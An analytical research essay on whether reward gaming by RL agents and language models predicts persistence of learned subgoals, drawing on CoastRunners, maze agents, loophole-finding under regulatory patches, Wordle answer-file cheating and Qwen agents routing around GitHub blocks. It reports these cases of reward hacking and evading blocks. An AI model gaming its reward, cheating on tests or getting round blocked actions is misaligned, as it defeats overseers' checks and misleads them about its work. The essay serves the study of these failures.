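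Now suppose the points stop, the boat can see its score, and its weights are frozen. A boat acting from habit or terminal valuation would keep circling with probability 0.95, and a reward-seeking boat with probability 0.10. If the boat keeps circling, the probability of reward-seeking falls from 30 percent to 4, while habit rises to 82 percent and terminal valuation to 14. Habit is still six times as likely as terminal valuation. To distinguish them, the observer could move the targets to an unfamiliar inlet. Suppose a boat that values targets would go there with probability 0.9, and either of the other kinds with probability 0.1. If the boat goes there, the probability of terminal valuation rises to 59 percent and that of habit falls to 39. Recordings of the original circling could not have raised terminal valuation from 10 percent to 59, as these two changes to the game did.

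The starting probabilities have to come from another source, such as experience with similar agents. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a summary of a discussion at a summer school, discusses whether training favours simple goals among the many that fit an agent's behaviour. If it does, a simple steering habit should have a high starting probability. For a language model, OpenAI's finding that o3 became more responsive to graders' preferences during reinforcement learning is a reason to give reward-seeking a higher starting probability. That finding doesn't apply to a boat-steering agent that was never trained on text about graders.

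### A CoastRunners test that could show retention

A better experiment would keep the course, the lagoon and the reappearing targets, but withdraw the points for targets and give 50 points for finishing. It would need three boats with the same network and the same amount of training:

- The circling boat trains on the original score until it circles.
- The capped boat earns points for each target only once per race, plus 50 for finishing, so its best policy is to race and hit targets on the way.
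- The plain boat only ever earns points for finishing, although the same targets float in the water.

Comparing the circling boat with the plain one would measure retention. Anyone who argues from gaming to retention has to show that gaming adds something to the effect of having been rewarded for targets, and comparing the circling boat with the capped one would test that.

A frozen run would add little, since the circling boat would almost certainly keep circling.

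Continued training needs more care because a boat that always circles never crosses the finish line, so it never earns the 50 points that could teach it to race. The researchers could start some runs a few boat lengths from the line and record how often the boat leaves the lagoon by itself.

Two writers in an online discussion disagreed about almost exactly this case, a boat rewarded only for winning. One argued that the boat's circles would vary in size and that it would win sooner with smaller ones, so training would shrink them until they disappeared. The other replied that a steering habit stays in the network until something overwrites it, and that although training would remove the circles in theory, real training never runs to its theoretical limit. Neither ran the experiment, and both could be right, depending on how often the boat reaches the finish and how long training lasts.

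Changing the boat's beliefs about scoring is difficult because nothing suggests that it has any. If the boat can see the score, the researchers could keep the number on the screen rising after the points have stopped. A boat that follows the number would stay while the number rose and leave when it froze.

The usefulness test would come last, once all three boats finish reliably. The researchers would freeze the weights and put targets in an inlet off the course, where every visit delays the finish. Suppose that in 100 races the circling boat enters the inlet 30 times, the capped boat 28 times and the plain boat 5 times. Measured against the plain boat, retention is 25 percentage points in the circling boat and 23 in the capped boat, so gaming has added almost nothing. If the capped boat entered the inlet only 6 times, gaming would be a good warning of retention, at least for agents like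 this one.

### From persistence back to a faulty reward

An agent's continued pursuit of a subgoal that earns nothing does not show that training rewarded the subgoal or that the reward was faulty. The keys-and-chests agent pursues keys even though its training never rewarded them, and its reward for opening chests was what the designers intended.

A penalty for surplus keys would not have changed the policy the agent learned, because no key was ever surplus in the training mazes and the penalty would never have applied. To change the policy, the designers had to change the mazes.

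The agent that followed a misleading partner around coloured spheres is an even clearer case. It accumulated negative reward as it went (DeepMind, 2022), so the reward function correctly penalised the behaviour.

An agent can also keep pursuing something that training rewarded, even if the reward had no flaw. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. An agent gained 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 for every other move. After 3 million steps, most of the agents trained for another 3 million with a different object as the goal. Brown and Young then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, placing both objects in each of 100 mazes per pair and recording which one the agent reached first.

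The agents still favoured the shapes and colours of their first goal, even when the second goal shared none of them. They had not gamed the reward, because reaching the object was both the whole task and what was rewarded at each stage. Of the experiments with small agents, this is the closest to retention as defined here, since the old object had earned its own reward and that reward had stopped. However, the old object had been the whole goal, not a step towards one. Also, in the runs behind this result, the second set of mazes contained only the new object. The agents therefore could not learn during training that the old object was no longer rewarded, so the result is weak evidence of how well a preference survives when pursuing it puts the agent at a disadvantage.

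*“Inner Alignment Failures” Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*, a forum post, defends the inference from persistence to a faulty objective. It uses "outer" for faults in the objective a designer sets and "inner" for faults in what the system learns. It argues that if training succeeds in optimizing its objective, a failure to carry over to new situations is "always an outer alignment failure". This argument applies to the keys only if the objective includes the choice of training mazes as well as the rule for awarding points. A designer may define it that way, and the keys then reveal a fault in the objective, but that fault is still not in the reward.

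*On the Confusion between Inner and Outer Misalignment* recommends deciding in advance which responsibilities belong to the reward and which to the rest of training. *Outer vs inner misalignment* focuses on causes instead. An agent's behaviour in a test depends on the rewards it received in training and on how its policy generalizes, not on how the old reward function would score the test. Focusing on causes seems more useful because researchers can investigate each one separately. The persistence of a subgoal is a good reason to check what the agent was rewarded for, but it isn't enough to establish what that was.

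### Sorting the cases

To find out whether gaming predicts retention, we would need to compare how often agents later showed retention when they had gamed a reward and when they hadn't. The table sorts the main cases by what researchers observed.

| | Kept pursuing something that no longer helped | Stopped when it no longer helped |
|---|---|---|
| **Gamed a reward** | TEST NEVER RUN. ChatGPT's calculator habit is the nearest candidate, but OpenAI's figures don't isolate the effect of removing the reward. | TEST NEVER RUN. The CoastRunners boat and the models that kept rotating pictures could belong here or in the cell to the left. |
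| **Did not game a reward** | Brown and Young's agents favoured old goals. The keys-and-chests agent and the shield collector also persisted, but without ever having earned a bonus for the subgoal. | Agents that had practised on boards without monsters took shields at about the chance rate once the monsters were gone. They had never earned a bonus for shields either. |

The top row, for agents that gamed their rewards, contains famous cases but no usable results. All the controlled evidence about keeping a subgoal comes from agents that did not game their rewards, so we can't tell whether gaming makes an agent more or less likely to keep one. More examples of gaming alone would not help. For example, Dharna and colleagues describe agents in a 2021 competition on NetHack, a dungeon game, that stayed on the early levels killing monsters for points and neglected the quest that wins the game.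 These agents belong in the top row, but we don't know whether they would keep a subgoal after its reward was removed.

### Loopholes that survive a patch

Some reports of gaming do describe behavior that lasts. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a language model to devise strategies under simulated regulations, such as the rules on airline tickets or drug patents. Whenever the model found a loophole, the program wrote a patch in plain language and added it to the model's instructions. Across 100 rounds of training in five of these settings, scores mostly peaked early, but the model kept finding loopholes. Its later plans often reused the same mechanism in wording that looked more compliant.

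A model that clings to an old trick after it has stopped scoring well sounds like a case of retention. The way Liu and colleagues calculated the reward suggests a simpler explanation:

reward = 0 if the plan breaks a patch; otherwise eligibility + rank

Eligibility is 1 if the plan beats the best score so far and 0.5 if it doesn't. Rank, from 0 to 1, depends on how the plan compares with the others in its group. A plan that reused an old mechanism and scored poorly therefore still earned at least 0.5, provided its wording got past the patches, whereas a plan that broke a patch earned nothing. Training thus rewarded the model for keeping the mechanism and changing the wording. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that exploitation persists "unless a patch repairs the reward function itself".

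The researchers also measured how long loopholes survived repeated patching, and found that those discovered through reinforcement learning lasted longer than those from a search that varied and recombined prompts. Survival here is a property of the rules, because a loophole survives if the patches fail to close it, regardless of who uses it. To test for retention, the researchers would have to change the scoring so that the old mechanism earned nothing, then count how often the trained model still proposed it, compared with a model never trained on those regulations.

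Blocking one route to a reward is likewise different from ending the reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that when the developers of the Qwen models blocked certain actions on the code-sharing site GitHub, their agents tried to get around the block with other commands. Passing the task still earned the reward, so even an agent with no attachment to any particular trick had reason to look for another.

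Dharna and colleagues describe a case from the strategy game StarCraft II in which designers stopped rewarding an exploit. Agents earned reward for damaging enemy units, including damage to shields that grow back. They learned to let the shields recover and then hit them again, instead of destroying the units. After the designers patched this exploit, agents found a way to break the game's simulator. If these were the same agents, still learning, they had dropped the old behaviour for whatever earned reward next, which is the opposite of retention. If the designers had started again with untrained agents, there was no old behaviour to retain.

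### Cheating described as addictive

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) report in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* that cheating by language models is "addictive". In each run, a model played ten games of the word-guessing puzzle Wordle in a row, with a memory of the earlier games. It could also browse a set of files, one of which contained the answer, and opening that file counted as cheating. Three models played 20 runs each. Often a model played several games before it found the file, but once it had cheated, it almost always cheated again. Models cheated much more often after an earlier cheat than they did overall.

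The file still gave the right answer in every game, and the model remembered where to find it. The word "addictive" is therefore misleading, because it suggests a craving that outlasts its usefulness. Imagine 20 runs of ten games each, in which half the models never find the file and half find it in the fifth game and use it from then on. Across all the runs, the models cheat in 60 of 200 games, or 30 percent, but after a first cheat the rate is 100 percent. We should therefore expect a large gap between the two rates when models simply remember a shortcut, even if their preference for it has not grown.

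Differences between models could also widen the gap. If one model cheats often and another rarely does, most games that follow a cheat will come from the first. A model's weights don't change during a run, so the effect must come from its memory or from differences that existed before the first game.

Other results from Roth and colleagues are also consistent with models using cheating as a shortcut when it helps. With most models and games, cheating became more common as the puzzles got harder, and forbidding it reduced it but did not eliminate it. A real test of addiction would be to put a wrong answer in the file after the fifth game and let the model discover that it is wrong. If the model kept opening the file after several wrong answers, and did so more often than a model that had never used it successfully, that would be something close to retention. Researchers could also make the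 puzzles so easy that looking up the answer takes longer than solving them.

### When gaming might still be a warning

Gaming and retention may still be related. The parcel robot that cycles its key for a whole shift collects fifty bonuses, while a well-behaved robot collects one, so twenty shifts of gaming provide as many rewarded pickups as a thousand ordinary shifts. A behaviour with that much reinforcement may take longer to fade, since the fading equation predicts a longer delay the closer a behaviour has come to 100 percent. Brown and Young's results also support a link, because they suggest that an old, well-rewarded preference can interfere with a new one. When the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agents valued it more than if it had appeared only in the second goal, and they learned to value the new goal's other feature much less.

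This is a good argument, but it is about the amount of reinforcement, and gaming is only one way to accumulate it. A robot that fetched one key per parcel for years could eventually receive as many rewards as one that gamed the bonus. The number of rewards is also only a rough measure of how much they changed the policy, because once a policy picks up the key almost every time, further bonuses hardly change it. Designers could judge fading better from their records of what they rewarded and how often the agent tried anything else than from whether anyone called the behaviour gaming. In the CoastRunners experiment, the capped boat could train for extra races until it had earned as many points from targets as the circling boat. Any remaining difference would then be harder to attribute to the number of rewards.

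Both failures may also have a common cause. Suppose half of all projects use careless bonuses and half use careful ones. With careless bonuses, 60 percent of agents game the bonus and 40 percent show retention. With careful ones, 10 percent do each. Within each kind of project, gaming has no effect on retention. Across all projects, though, agents that game their bonus show retention 36 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the rest, because they are more likely to come from careless projects. Gaming is therefore a useful warning of retention for someone who knows nothing else about the project, but not for an engineer who has already read the bonus rule and found it careless, since the chance of retention is then 40 percent whether or not the agent games the bonus.

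A general tendency to cheat would be another common cause, but the evidence for one is mixed. In Anthropic's models, learning to cheat led to other misconduct. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a report on models trained to cheat on coding tasks, found almost no misconduct beyond the cheating. Its models sometimes passed up obvious shortcuts, and they seemed to have learned a set of tricks for particular contexts and a slight preference for using them, "rather than a general disposition". A commenter on the report recalls other attempts to produce wider misconduct in this way that went unpublished because they failed. If that is right, the published results make a general tendency look more common than it is.

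The most practical reply is that the distinction may not matter for safety. In the discussion of *2025-Era Reward Hacking*, a reader of Turner's essay asks how anyone's plans should change depending on whether an AI aims at reward or only behaves as if it did, since the two seem "basically equivalent" outside a few unusual situations. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) raises a similar possibility about unintended goals. It notes that the examples so far conclusively show only that systems behave as if they had such goals, but adds that a sufficiently capable system that behaves this way is misaligned in practice, whatever is going on inside it.

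Some measures of harm don't depend on its cause. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) compares an agent's results with how well things would go with no agent, and with the value of a world that bears no relation to what people want, as if all their past efforts had been undone. In the paper's grid example, these two reference values are about 7.8 and 0. An agent that brought the value down to 3.9 would have gone halfway to catastrophe, whether it had gamed a bonus or kept an old subgoal.

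A company that expects a system to cause serious harm should hold it back without waiting to find out whether the agent is gaming a shaped reward or pursuing a subgoal it kept from training. The diagnosis matters when choosing a repair. Correcting a bonus may do little about a subgoal the agent has already learned to pursue, and more varied training won't stop an agent from repeatedly picking up and dropping a key if each pickup still earns a point. A team that chooses the wrong repair may also believe it has solved the problem.

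### How often people make the mistake

Clear published examples of either mistake are hard to find. OpenAI's original post introduces the boat as an example of an agent "prioritizing the acquisition of reward signals above other measures of success". Dharna and colleagues write that algorithms like the boat's "are simply trying to maximize their score". If meant literally, both phrases go beyond the evidence, since a boat with only a steering habit would have behaved the same way. But they describe the boat as interested in points rather than targets, and neither source predicts that it would keep circling after the points were removed.

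*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, correctly distinguishes the two failures but uses an awkward example. A student who games the reward copies homework for a good grade, while one with a misgeneralized goal has internalized "getting an A+" and cheats on the final exam. The survey adds that an internalized goal persists "even without external incentives". But the final exam is also graded, so both students are cheating for a grade. A student who cheated on an ungraded practice test would better illustrate a goal that persists without the reward.

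Rogero's review has a better example of the opposite mistake, which is treating a failure to generalize as reward hacking. It says that models trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays "reward hacked" by recognising which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia, and then did much worse on unfamiliar scans. As described, the models failed to generalize. They were scored on whether they identified pneumonia, which was what their designers wanted, and the shortcut failed when the hospitals changed. During training, the shortcut does meet Rogero's broad definition of reward hacking, which covers any undesirable strategy that scores highly. But the term could lead a reader to look for a fault in the score when the remedy is scans from more hospitals.

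Sometimes the available facts fit both descriptions. *AI Alignment* (2023), another survey, discusses chatbots that give detailed answers to harmful requests. Such a chatbot is gaming its reward if the people rating answers during training gave high marks to detailed but harmful ones, and has generalized badly if they gave those answers low marks. Ngo and colleagues report a conjecture that bad generalization explains why InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot, competently answered questions about how to commit crimes. The ratings from its training would do much to show which explanation is right, but further conversations with it would not.

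An informal quiz suggests that specialists can be inconsistent about this too. More than ten full-time alignment researchers considered an imaginary AI that writes useful code in training, where people judge its work correctly, but forces people to approve useless code after release. Most of them blamed the objective. In a second version, the AI had planned this all along and wrote good code only to win trust, and nearly all of them blamed what the AI had learned. The second version only adds detail to the first, so anyone sure of the second answer should at least have been unsure about the first. The researchers quickly changed their minds after discussing it.

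The quiz was small, and it tested how people label failures, not whether they expect an agent that games a reward to continue after the reward is removed. None of these writers cites the CoastRunners boat as proof that an agent will keep pursuing a subgoal once the reward is gone. The mistake is easy to make, but there is little evidence that people commonly make it in print.
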